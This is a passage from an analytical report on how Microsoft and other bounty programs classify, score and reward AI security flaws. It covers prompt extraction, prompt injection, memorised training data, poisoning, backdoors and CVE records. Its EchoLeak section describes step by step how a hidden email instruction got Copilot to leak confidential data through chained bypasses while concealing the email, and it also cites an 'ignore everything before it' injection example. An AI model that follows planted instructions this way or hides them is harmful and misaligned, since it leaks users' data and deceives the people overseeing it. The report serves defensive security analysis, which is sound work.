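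He can then test the details. If the recovered prompt includes an instruction to refer every claim involving a rented car to a particular office, he can ask about a rented car and then about one the customer owns. A shared cache would, in principle, allow a stricter test, in which he sends the recovered text to the same supplier. The answer should begin sooner if the text matches the start of the insurer's real prompt, is long enough, and is sent in the same format. Only the insurer can confirm the recovered text, by comparing it with the original.

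Operators have some reasons to keep system prompts secret. A good prompt may take weeks of testing, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. A leaked prompt may also help an attacker. For example, if the insurer's prompt tells the assistant to approve repairs under $300 without asking for photographs, a fraudster who reads it will know to keep a false claim below that amount.

But a secret is hard to keep when the model reads it in every conversation with a stranger. The fraudster could also discover the $300 limit by submitting a few claims, so the insurer's software should check claims for fraud whether or not he knows the rule. Putting a database password in the prompt is a mistake, and the insurer should remove the password and change it rather than rely on the model not to reveal it. There is also a case for showing customers the rules an assistant follows when it handles their claims.

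The arguments against treating the prompt as a secret are stronger, at least as a basis for security ratings. Extracting a prompt doesn't by itself expose another customer's data or let the attacker do anything new. If the prompt contains a working password, the researcher can report the access it gives. Microsoft no longer counts prompt extraction as a vulnerability, and the November 2024 copy excludes it regardless of how sensitive the prompt is.

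## How do these flaws differ from conventional software flaws?

Suppose someone sees a patient's record in one of the insurer's assistant's replies, with her name, her date of birth and a diagnosis of epilepsy. Under Microsoft's rules, the text of the reply doesn't settle what kind of flaw this is, or whether it is one at all. At least five things could have gone wrong:

- The insurer keeps scanned letters in a cloud storage account and has left it open to everyone, so the assistant's search tool finds the letter there.
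- The insurer fine-tuned its model on the letter, and the model memorized it.
- The patient described her condition in her own chat, and the software loaded that chat into another customer's conversation.
- An attacker sent an employee an email with a hidden instruction. When the employee asks for a summary of his inbox, the assistant looks up the record and puts it in a link to the attacker's server.
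- The model made the record up.

The table applies the June 2026 copy of Microsoft's classification and Microsoft's older table for online services, assuming the record is customer data.

| Cause | Category | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Open storage account | Information disclosure | Critical |
| Memorized training data | Inferential disclosure (training data reconstruction) | Important |
| Another user's conversation | Inferential disclosure (input extraction) | Important |
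| Hidden instruction in an email | Inference manipulation (prompt injection) | Critical, or Important if the victim has to click |
| Invention | Not a security flaw | None |

The patient loses the same privacy in the first four cases, but the severity varies with the route. The amount of data exposed could partly justify this, since an open storage account exposes every letter to anyone who finds it, while extraction from a model usually yields a few fragments. But the tables grade data by sensitivity, not amount, so amount is at most an unstated reason for the difference.

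The insurer can usually find out why the model produced the record by checking a log of the model's input. If the record is in the input, the log should show whether it came from a file or another chat, and whether an email contained a request for it. If it isn't, the model generated the record from its weights, and a search of the training data should show whether it memorized the record or made it up. A researcher outside the company has neither the log nor the training data, so they may misclassify a real leak.

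### Revealed and inferred data

In August 2023 Microsoft described ordinary disclosure as revealing data directly and inferential disclosure as letting an attacker infer something about it. The two overlap. Training data reconstruction can produce the clinic's letter itself, as the open storage account does, so only the method makes it "inferential". Attackers have also long inferred data from ordinary software. If a login page shows "wrong password" for registered addresses and "unknown user" for the rest, anyone can find out who has an account. Microsoft rates this flaw, user enumeration, Important if the service doesn't limit or log the attempts. In blind SQL injection, the attacker adds yes-or-no conditions to a database query and infers the data from the page's behavior, one bit at a time.

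Timing leaks also predate language models. If a program checks a password character by character and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer for each correct character, so an attacker can work out the password one character at a time. The attack on shared prompt caches applies the same idea to language models.

### Proof and reproduction

Some AI flaws require statistical proof, mainly membership inference, property inference, and poisoning that only changes how often a model does something. Membership inference, for example, gives a probability that depends on assumptions about base rates, whereas a researcher who finds an SQL injection can show another customer's database row in the report. Other AI flaws are easier to prove. If a model outputs a long, exact copy of a private letter, that is almost as conclusive as the database row.

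More generally, these flaws are hard to reproduce because most assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. If an attack works in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A 95% chance of seeing it work at least once requires 59 attempts. Fixes are hard to verify for the same reason. If the attack fails 100 times in a row after a fix, its true success rate could still be almost 3%.

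MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises developers to run the same test several times and to test again whenever the model or its weights change. An update can also unintentionally make a flaw disappear after a researcher reports it but before an engineer first tries to reproduce it.

Conventional flaws can also be intermittent. A race condition, in which two operations occasionally happen in the wrong order, might appear once in thousands of runs. But once developers have found the faulty code, they can work out why it fails and why a fix won't. When the flaw is in a model's weights, the only evidence available is often a count of successes and failures.

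### Code, weights and repairs

MITRE's entry includes a small program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue entries. The user supplies the two entry numbers, and the program pastes them into the prompt. An attacker can type a number followed by an instruction to ignore everything before it and write a poem about parrots. A few lines of code fix this by rejecting any input that isn't formatted as an entry number.

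The cause and the repair are as easy to locate here as in any web flaw, but only because valid input has a fixed form. Legitimate claim letters are written in ordinary English, so the insurer can't reject every letter that contains an English sentence. It can limit what the assistant can do after reading a letter, which is also a code change.

No such line of code is at fault if the model has memorized the clinic's letter. The training program worked as intended, and the letter's traces are spread over many weights. The insurer can filter the output, or delete the letter from its data and repeat the fine-tuning from the supplier's original model. If the letter was in the supplier's pretraining data, removing it would mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of development, so the supplier would more likely filter the output and leave the letter out of its next model. Poisoning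 is harder to repair because the developer must first find the poisoned documents, which may look like ordinary ones.

Attacks that depend on the interface can be addressed more like conventional software flaws, with changes that don't require retraining the model. For example, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block or hinder the theft of a model's last layer, and several providers stopped sharing prompt caches among customers.

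Tampering by a supplier isn't new either. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an altered compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) that added a backdoor to the login program. The compiler also added the alteration to new versions of itself, so the source code of both programs looked clean. A company that buys a backdoored model is in much the same position. The main difference is that an expert could find Thompson's backdoor by reading the compiled instructions, while no comparably reliable method exists for finding a backdoor in a model's weights.

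### A victim other than the attacker

Someone who gets a chatbot to insult him harms no other user, so his finding falls under Microsoft's 2023 exclusion of effects limited to the attacker. Microsoft asked researchers to send such findings to the product's feedback channel, as they would an ordinary bug.

Microsoft applies a similar principle to web flaws. It rates cross-site scripting Critical if the attacker's code can steal a victim's login session without any action by the victim, and Low if victims have to type in the malicious code themselves.

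The inferential types have no separate test of this kind, because each already involves somebody else's data or model.

The later wording for prompt injection rates only the theft of another user's data and privileged actions on that user's behalf, which leaves out harm to the company that runs the assistant. Suppose a fraudster persuades the insurer's assistant to approve his own false claim. The insurer loses money, but he has taken nobody's data and acted only in his own account. Under a literal reading, he has only influenced the model's output, which has no severity rating. But if the assistant approves claims with an employee's permissions, he could argue that he performed a privileged action on the employee's behalf. Microsoft also reserves the right to classify cases that its document doesn't cover.

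### Harmful and false content

The June 2026 copy lists hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, election falsehoods and help with chemical or biological weapons among the content-related issues that Microsoft handles separately. Microsoft decides whether a report of such an issue is in scope for investigation but doesn't assign it a severity. It considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Its security team doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to the reporting features in Microsoft's products instead.

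In *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, Barlow (2026) defends this sort of separation. If a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order, that breaches confidentiality and the usual security scores apply. If the chatbot produces hateful language on request, no data has leaked and no tool has done anything it wasn't meant to do. The damage depends on the audience, and would be far worse in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow recommends a severity table based on each customer's worst outcomes. Intigriti sells help with building such tables, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

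The invented patient record fits neither process well. It discloses nothing, so it isn't a security flaw. Microsoft's nearest content type, information integrity, covers false content created "with the intent to deceive", and the model's mistake involves no such intent. But the false diagnosis could still hurt a real person with the same name.

### EchoLeak and the limits of the labels

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how several of these routes can combine. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack in four steps, each bypassing a different protection.

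The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, including one not to mention the email. To get past the classifier meant to catch such instructions, the attacker worded them as a request to the human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about his work, its search brought the email into the model's input, and Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer.

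Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in an alternative notation that puts the address at the end of the text. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker had Copilot write the address as an image address, which the employee's program would load automatically. The program loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, and that service passed the information to the attacker.

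Only the classifier was meant to recognize malicious instructions. The other three protections were conventional web code, as were many of the reported repairs, such as stripping images and the alternative links from incoming messages. Those repairs block a route for leaking data but don't stop the model from following instructions in an email.

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak in May 2025, and the public learned of the flaw on June 11. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the research.

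### How the public records describe Copilot's flaws

Security teams track flaws with three public systems. CVE gives each flaw an identifier (EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711), CWE is MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, and CVSS is a formula that scores severity from 0 to 10.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record in a public database, is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The title describes the effect of the attack but not the method, though the summary mentions "Ai command injection", the term Microsoft introduced in 2023. Under Microsoft's AI classification, the flaw would be a prompt injection rated Critical, because an outsider could take another user's data without that user clicking anything.

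The weakness code doesn't identify it as an AI flaw either. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record last modified in August 2025, lists CWE-77, the code for command injection. According to the change log in another copy, *CVE-2025-32711*, the code changed on February 20, 2026 to CWE-74, which covers injection of any kind. MITRE had added a specific code for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in November 2024. Microsoft's choice is defensible, since MITRE notes that a different code may fit when the instruction arrives through a third party's document. But GitLab used CWE-1427 for a rather similar flaw, which let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

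The record in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) is even less informative. It has the same title as EchoLeak's, and its summary mentions only "improper validation of specified type of input". It doesn't show whether the flaw involved the model's behavior or just the code around it. A Microsoft employee found the flaw, and customers didn't have to do anything. The record for a third Copilot flaw, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), also has this title.

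Microsoft's scores for EchoLeak and CVE-2026-24307 differ from those of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs.

| | EchoLeak, Microsoft | EchoLeak, NVD | CVE-2026-24307, Microsoft | CVE-2026-24307, NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim must do something | No | No | Yes | No |
| Damage extends beyond the flawed component | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High | High | High |
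| Loss of integrity | Low | None | High | None |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Most of the gap between EchoLeak's severity scores comes from whether the damage is judged to extend beyond the flawed component. Judging that it does would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low loss of integrity would raise it to 9.3. This is hard to judge for an assistant, because one can treat the employee's mail and files as separate systems that Copilot exposed, or treat everything Copilot may read as part of Copilot.

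The two organizations disagree on whether CVE-2026-24307 required any action by the victim. Microsoft said it did, but still rated the flaw Critical. If the flaw was a prompt injection, it would have been rated only Important under Microsoft's AI classification.

These records make it hard to count AI flaws. In mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under the code for prompt injection, and EchoLeak was not one of them. A more careful count has to use the records' descriptions. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built an automated system to sort the records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models. Even this approach is of little use when a summary is as vague as that of CVE-2026-24307.

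### Should a model have its own CVE?

A CVE for an application such as Copilot is uncontroversial, but whether flaws in a model itself should get one is disputed. In July 2023 the CVE Program's board gave "a model training issue" as an example of something that is not a vulnerability (CVE Program, 2023). By December 2024 a board member was warning that outside organizations might set the rules if the program didn't (CVE Program, 2024). The program's AI working group then asked its members which cases deserved an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook from the group, which held that most problems arise in applications and not in the models they use.

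NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models because a CVE should help users find and fix a particular weakness. Any model that strangers can query freely is open to extraction and inference attacks to some degree, so a CVE for one model would only describe a general property of machine learning. NVIDIA compares the model to the database in a blind SQL injection. The database answers queries as designed, and the flaw is in the application that lets an attacker write them.

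The comparison works well for model theft that relies on overly detailed scores, because an application can stop returning them. It is weaker for memorized records. A repaired web application can check which rows a customer may see before it queries the database. The insurer's application can't limit the model to the memorized letters that a customer may see, because the model's weights aren't divided into records with permissions. Models also differ in which letters they have memorized, so a warning about a particular model could be useful to the companies that run it.

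NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned. The backdoor is in a specific set of weights, and users can check whether they have that file. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from will often work better. This exception is close to Microsoft's former category of model manipulation. It is hard to reconcile with the CVE board's 2023 example unless "training issue" meant only accidental faults.

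Vendors differ on whether to assign CVEs to flaws in hosted services, where customers can't install a repair and may not need to know about it. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVEs for cloud flaws that require no customer action, and Google followed. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. A flaw like EchoLeak in a service that OpenAI hosts would therefore usually get no CVE, so comparing CVE counts would make Microsoft's assistant look worse than OpenAI's for reasons unrelated to security.

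A separate list, the AI Vulnerability Database, accepts problems that CVE might reject, and each entry can collect several reports. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts only 40 public entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and notes that the database doesn't cover flaws in deployed systems.

### Weakness codes and scores for AI

MITRE added a guide to AI weaknesses, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, to its catalogue in April 2026. Of its 17 entries, 13 are general software weaknesses such as cross-site scripting and missing authorization. The four specific to AI are prompt injection, failure to handle subtly altered inputs, failure to check a model's output, and badly chosen settings for generating answers. None covers poisoned training data or inference about that data, so the two categories Microsoft added for these problems have no matching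 codes.

MITRE explains that AI research mostly describes attacks, while its catalogue describes the weaknesses that make attacks possible, and the two are still hard to separate. For example, "membership inference" is an attack, and the underlying weakness might be overfitting, an interface that returns too much detail, or the decision to train on private letters. MITRE also doubts that the difference between code and data matters as much as AI researchers think, because it defines a weakness by a product's insecure behavior, whatever causes it.

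*CORTEX* (2025) criticizes the CVSS formula for having no adjustments for AI-specific risks and ignoring the stages of a model's development. OWASP is working on an extension to CVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds measures such as a system's degree of autonomy and the risk that someone manipulates its goals (Huang, *Decoding the Future of AI Security*). OWASP released version 0.8 on March 19 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

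The extension is for agents, which can act on their own. Its extra measures would be somewhat relevant to EchoLeak, but they are much less relevant to the clinic's letter, which a model can leak without any autonomy. CVSS also doesn't measure how likely an attacker's conclusion is to be correct, so a membership attack that is right half the time can get the same score as one that is right 99% of the time.

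## How has Microsoft changed its categories and awards since 2023?

Microsoft uses two documents to set the award for an AI flaw. The classification gives the flaw's severity, and the bounty program's page gives the award for that severity. Microsoft revises the two separately. The bounty pages have dated revision histories, but readers have to compare copies of the classification from different dates to see how it has changed.

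### The awards for AI flaws

When the bounty opened in October 2023, Microsoft paid the same amounts in all three categories. According to the award table in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*, it paid up to $15,000 for a Critical flaw, up to $6,000 for an Important one, and nothing for Moderate or Low flaws.

In April 2024 Microsoft changed the product covered from Bing to Copilot, and on November 19, 2024 it raised the awards. The revision history doesn't give the size of the increase, but a copy of the page from shortly afterwards lists awards of exactly twice the launch amount at every level of severity and report quality.

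The increase didn't last, and by May 2026 the same page, now titled Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, listed awards for AI flaws well below those at launch. The table gives the amounts for reports of high, medium and low quality. The last column applies only to inference manipulation and inferential disclosure, because Microsoft had removed model manipulation by then.

| Severity | October 2023 | November 2024 | May 2026 |
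|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $15,000 / $10,000 / $6,000 | $30,000 / $20,000 / $12,000 | $8,000 / $5,000 / $2,000 |
| Important | $6,000 / $3,000 / $2,000 | $12,000 / $6,000 / $4,000 | $4,000 / $2,500 / $1,250 |
| Moderate | $0 | $0 | $1,000 / $500 / $250 |

Microsoft did not list a reduction in the revision history. The most likely date is May 16, 2025, when Microsoft "updated" the award table without saying how, but it had also reworked the table in January and February of that year. The page still offers awards of up to $30,000, so someone who looked only at the maximum would miss the cut. In May 2026, only two conventional flaws, code injection and unsafe deserialization, could earn that much. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds an object from data an attacker controls and may run the attacker's code.

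### Conventional flaws and moderate severity

At first the award table contained only the three AI categories, and Microsoft directed reports of flaws in Copilot's related online services to its Microsoft 365 program. It added new vulnerability types to the table on January 21, 2025. The revision entry doesn't list them, but the May 2026 table has twelve conventional types, including cross-site scripting, broken authentication and ordinary information disclosure.

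In February 2025, Microsoft announced in *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* that engineers would rate Copilot reports under its classification for online services as well as the one for AI. In the same post, Microsoft extended awards to flaws of Moderate severity, with a maximum of $5,000.

This mattered for inferential disclosure because Microsoft rates membership inference and property inference Moderate at most. Until February 2025, neither could earn an award under the table, even with confidential training data and perfect proof. The new awards are small. In the May 2026 table, Moderate inferential disclosure earns at most $1,000. Microsoft pays $5,000 for a Moderate flaw only if it is code injection or unsafe deserialization.

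### Business products and the 2026 live event

On April 17, 2025, Microsoft added AI awards to an older bounty for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. Dynamics 365 is a set of business applications for work such as sales, finance and customer service. Power Platform lets companies build their own applications and, with a tool called Copilot Studio, chat assistants. In a March 2026 copy of the bounty page, both remaining AI categories pay up to $30,000 for a Critical flaw, up to $20,000 for an Important one and nothing for a Moderate one. Microsoft had increased awards in this program in December 2025, but the revision history doesn't specify which.

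If the insurer had built its assistant in Copilot Studio, this program would cover a flaw in Microsoft's service but generally not a mistake in how the insurer set up the assistant. Microsoft says that flaws in user-created apps and misconfigurations by users or administrators typically don't earn awards.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant affected by EchoLeak, had its own bounty program only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, as part of a live hacking event called Zero Day Quest. Only event participants could earn awards. The program covered the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and several other applications. For both AI categories, Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for a Critical flaw and up to $4,000 for an Important one, the same as in the consumer program. It paid nothing for Moderate flaws, which ruled out membership inference. It also excluded flaws in agents that users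 had built insecurely.

### Online services in scope by default

Until late 2025, Microsoft generally gave awards only for vulnerabilities in products that one of its bounty programs listed. In December, Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) extended eligibility to any critical vulnerability with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on the company's online services, including services without a bounty program. New services are in scope as soon as Microsoft releases them. The rule also covers flaws in other companies' code and in open-source code if they affect a Microsoft service.

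The awards under this rule are fairly low. In a copy of its guidelines from December 2026, Microsoft offers a standard award of $5,000 for a complete report of a Critical flaw and $2,500 for an Important one. A flaw must also have one of four effects: elevation of privilege, information disclosure, remote code execution or spoofing. Inferential disclosure isn't on the list. A researcher who reconstructed private training data from a model could argue that the effect is information disclosure, and the guidelines do refer to the AI classification for severity. But that classification treats inferential disclosure and information disclosure as separate categories, so the argument might not succeed.

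According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the new rule brought in more than 300 additional reports and more than $800,000 in awards that would not have qualified before. The article doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

### From command injection to prompt injection

The wording of the AI classification changed more than its category names suggest. The table compares the August 2023 announcement with later copies of the classification.

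| | August 2023 | November 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | "Command injection", rated by who sees the answer or is affected by it | "Prompt injection", rated by security impact | "Prompt injection", rated by security impact |
| Extracting a system prompt | Rated by the sensitivity of the prompt | Not in scope | Not a vulnerability |
| Poisoning a model or its data | Rated higher if it could affect other users | Critical or Low | No category |
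| Copying a model | "Model stealing" | "Model stealing" | "Model theft" |

In 2023 Microsoft chose "command injection" as a stricter term than the more common "prompt injection". In The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024), Microsoft's Andrew Paverd treated the two terms as interchangeable, referring to "command injection or prompt injection". By November 2024 Microsoft used only "prompt injection" in the classification, but it kept the definition strict by requiring "a specific security impact".

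The new name also avoided confusion with command injection in web security, which usually means getting a server to run operating-system commands. Microsoft now offers up to $20,000 for that flaw, while an AI flaw with the same name would earn up to $8,000. Microsoft doesn't give this as its reason, and it changed the name before it added the row for the web security flaw to its award table.

Microsoft changed its test for severity more substantially. In August 2023, severity depended on who saw the manipulated answer or was affected by it. By November 2024, it depended on whether an attacker could take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, and Microsoft treated anything less as a content-related issue.

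Microsoft applied the same test to input perturbation, although it suits that type poorly. Suppose someone makes barely visible changes to another customer's photographs so that an insurer's model grades a wrecked car as "scratched" and the customer is underpaid. In 2023 Microsoft would have given this a higher severity because the model's answer affected a decision about another person. Under the later wording, read literally, it is a content-related issue, alongside hate speech and election falsehoods, because the attacker has not taken the customer's data and it is doubtful that they have performed a privileged action on her behalf. In the November 2024 copy, Microsoft still asked whether a poisoned model made decisions that affected other users, so it judged the same harm differently depending on whether the attacker had altered the model or the photograph.

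The classification later came to cover content as well. Paverd said in July 2024 that Microsoft was focusing on security issues but had "a plan to think even more broadly about this". By May 2026 Microsoft was calling the document the "Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications" on its bounty page. It asked researchers to report content problems through the same portal as security flaws, under the heading "AI derived harm", though these reports don't earn bounties.

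### From invited to excluded: system prompts

Microsoft completely reversed its position on system prompts. Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* reported that, at the launch in October 2023, the outcomes Microsoft wanted researchers to look for included revealing Bing's "internal workings and prompts". Microsoft's classification at the time rated such a flaw by how sensitive the prompt was.

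On November 26, 2024, Microsoft removed the bounty page's section on in-scope vulnerabilities and directed researchers to the classification instead. The November 2024 copy of the classification marks prompt extraction "Not in scope" for prompts of any sensitivity. But the bounty page that month excluded only cases in which the model hallucinated and "supposedly" leaked its prompt, and didn't mention real leaks. The May 2026 page excludes any attack that aims to leak even part of a system prompt.

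Microsoft's change from "not in scope" to "not a vulnerability" did not affect payment. But in 2023 Microsoft still wanted the product's team to hear about findings that were "not in scope", whereas "not a vulnerability" implies that there is nothing to fix.

### The removal of model manipulation

On September 16, 2025, Microsoft deleted the model manipulation row from the award tables of both the Copilot program and the Dynamics 365 and Power Platform program. In both revision histories, Microsoft wrote that it did this "to align with" its classification for AI systems.

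If so, Microsoft had already removed the category from the classification, where it still appeared in November 2024. Neither revision history explains that removal, so the stated reason doesn't fully explain why Microsoft dropped the category. The following explanations are inferences.

Microsoft may have decided that the category overlapped with conventional flaws. An attacker must usually break into something first to tamper with training code, and the Copilot table had covered many kinds of break-ins since January 2025. But Microsoft added model manipulation to the Dynamics 365 and Power Platform table in April 2025, or perhaps in August, when it revised the AI awards. That program had been paying for conventional flaws since 2019, so if overlap was the reason, Microsoft came to that view late.

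Microsoft may also have received few reports it could accept. An outsider usually can't train the control model needed to show that poisoning caused an effect, and can't safely poison a model that customers are using. This would explain why Microsoft kept inferential disclosure, which researchers can test by sending ordinary requests from their own accounts. But Microsoft hasn't published counts of reports by category on its bounty pages, so this is hard to check.

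Another possible explanation is that Microsoft couldn't repair many of the affected models. On its May 2026 Copilot page, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. If a backdoor entered one of those models during pretraining, OpenAI would have to remove it. This explanation is weaker because it applies equally to memorized training data, for which Microsoft still offers awards.

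In the last copy that contains the category, Microsoft rated poisoning Critical whenever other people used the affected model. The removal, whatever the reason, is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft considers poisoning harmless.

### Where would a report of poisoning go now?

The answer depends mostly on how the attacker got the poison into the model.

Suppose a researcher discovers that any Copilot user can write to a storage account that holds training examples. This is an access control failure, for which Microsoft offers up to $20,000 if it is Critical and up to $10,000 if it is Important. The classification for online services grades data by the harm that its improper disclosure, modification or destruction would cause, so it also covers data that an attacker can change but not read. Such a report is also easier to prove than model manipulation was, because the researcher only has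 to show that he could have changed the examples, without training a model or demonstrating a backdoor.

A report that involves no break-in is much harder to classify. Someone who buys an expired domain, or posts comments on thousands of public pages, may poison a model without touching any Microsoft system. The Copilot table has no row for this. The researcher could classify the flaw by its effect, for example as information disclosure if the backdoor made Copilot send a user's files to a stranger. If the backdoor only made Copilot recommend a fraudulent garage, Microsoft might well call that a content-related issue and pay nothing.

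The standard award wouldn't help much in that case, because its four eligible effects don't include tampering or poisoning. The guidelines also exclude reports that depend on "manipulation of data", network access or a physical attack at Microsoft's premises. The clause seems to be about intruders at Microsoft's buildings, but "manipulation of data" on its own would also describe data poisoning.

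Microsoft's Dynamics 365 and Power Platform program still lists tampering, with awards of up to $8,000. In 2024 Microsoft used that term for changes to a model's weights after training and kept poisoning as a separate category. It could now treat both as tampering, since it reserves the right to classify flaws that the document doesn't cover. A Critical poisoning report would then earn at most $8,000, compared with the $30,000 Microsoft offered for one in Copilot in November 2024.

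If the poisoning originated with a supplier, the report may belong with that supplier. Microsoft's December 2025 rule covers other companies' code when it affects a Microsoft service, and the guidelines refer more broadly to third-party "components", which could include a ready-made model or a dataset. But Microsoft doesn't pay for a third-party flaw that another company's bounty already covers.

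### What the same leak earns in different programs

The next table shows the highest award listed in each of three programs in 2026 for a high-quality report about confidential data.

| Flaw and severity | Consumer Copilot (May) | Microsoft 365 Copilot event (February–March) | Dynamics 365 and Power Platform (March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (Moderate) | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Training data reconstruction (Important) | $4,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
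| Model theft (Critical) | $8,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Ordinary information disclosure (Important) | $6,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Ordinary information disclosure (Critical) | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |

If the clinic's letter about the patient with epilepsy had leaked from Microsoft's consumer Copilot, a researcher who got the model to reproduce it from its training data could expect at most $4,000. A researcher who found the same letter in an open storage account could expect up to $12,000, or $20,000 if Microsoft treated the flaw as improper access control. The memorized letter earns less because Microsoft classifies it as less severe and also pays less for inferential disclosure than for ordinary disclosure of the same severity.

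The Dynamics 365 and Power Platform program reverses the order. Reconstructing the letter could earn $20,000, while ordinary disclosure earns at most $12,000. Disclosure that crosses from one customer organization's data to another's has a special award of $20,000. Microsoft doesn't explain why it offers five times as much for the same AI flaw in this program. Part of the reason may be that companies keep a great deal of customer data in these products, but Microsoft 365 Copilot also handles confidential business data, and its event paid only the lower amounts.

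The award for reporting model theft is even harder to relate to the harm, because a working copy of a commercial model could be worth far more than $8,000 to a competitor. Bounties generally pay for a researcher's work and honesty rather than the value of what he could have stolen, and a conventional flaw that exposed the same weights would earn at most a few times as much. Still, a researcher who spends thousands of dollars on queries to demonstrate an extraction attack may lose money even if Microsoft accepts the report in full.

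These amounts are only a guide. Microsoft says it may pay more at its discretion, depending on the severity and impact of the flaw and the quality of the report. When a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest one. A prompt injection that ends in the theft of a user's files might therefore earn $12,000 for Critical information disclosure rather than $8,000 for inference manipulation, if Microsoft accepts that both apply. But Microsoft also says that flaws typically earn nothing if they belong to a category for which it is investigating "broad mitigations", and this could apply to an entire type of attack on AI.

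The instruction to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI may further reduce the number of eligible reports. If an OpenAI model used in Copilot reproduces text from its original training, the flaw is arguably OpenAI's. The same is true if someone steals that model's weights. Microsoft's awards for inferential disclosure would then apply mainly to models it had trained or fine-tuned itself and to leaks of other users' inputs. Microsoft doesn't say which flaws it considers OpenAI's.

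### The change of October 2026

The latest revision concerns report quality, not the categories. Microsoft (2026) announced in October that it would assess reports in all its bounty programs as "Complete" or "Not Complete", and the standard took effect on October 20.

In the Copilot table as of late November 2026, Microsoft pays the following for inferential disclosure:

| Severity | Complete | Not complete |
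|---|---|---|
| Critical | $8,000 | $800 |
| Important | $4,000 | $400 |
| Moderate | $1,000 | $100 |

The maximum awards are the same as in May, but weak reports now earn much less. In May, a low-quality report of a Critical flaw earned $2,000, a quarter of the maximum, whereas an incomplete one now earns $800, a tenth of the maximum. Microsoft also removed the medium-quality tier, so a report that would have earned $5,000 in May now earns either $8,000 or $800.

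This probably matters more for AI flaws than for conventional ones. Microsoft requires enough information for its engineers to "quickly reproduce, understand, and fix" the problem. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, an engineer may be unable to reproduce a leak quickly even from a careful report. Researchers can improve their chances by stating the success rate and the number of attempts, and including the conversation IDs of the successful ones.

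## How do other bounty programs define the same flaws?

On October 26, 2023, two weeks after Microsoft opened its AI bounty, Google (2023) published criteria for rewarding reports about its AI products. The criteria covered much the same flaws as Microsoft's, but Google set a condition for each type of flaw and excluded reports that didn't meet it. Microsoft mostly grades a flaw by how sensitive the data is or who is harmed, and the grade determines the award.

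### Google's conditions in 2023

The table gives the conditions that Google set for the flaws closest to Microsoft's two categories.

| Flaw | Condition for an award |
|---|---|
| Backdoor | A specific input reliably triggers it in a model that Google owns and operates, and the output changes a victim's account or data |
| Poisoned training data | It influences the output in a victim's session, and the output changes a victim's account or data |
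| Training data extraction | It reconstructs training text word for word and leaks sensitive, non-public information |
| Model theft | It obtains the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model |
| System prompt extraction | The prompt contains sensitive information |

Google's rule for poisoning was much narrower than Microsoft's. In 2024 Microsoft rated poisoning Critical if the affected model generated content that other users saw directly, whereas Google also required a change to somebody's account or data. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted would not have met Google's requirement, nor would the preference for Boeing over Airbus that Graf and colleagues tried to create. The backdoor from Hu and colleagues probably would have met it, because a script that runs on a victim's computer can change the victim's files.

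A backdoor may have been easier to prove to Google than to Microsoft. Microsoft wanted evidence that interference during training had caused the behavior, and getting that evidence usually requires a control model. Google mentions an attacker who covertly changes the model in its heading for the category, but in its entry for backdoors it asks only for bad behavior that a specific input reliably triggers, which outsiders can test from their own accounts.

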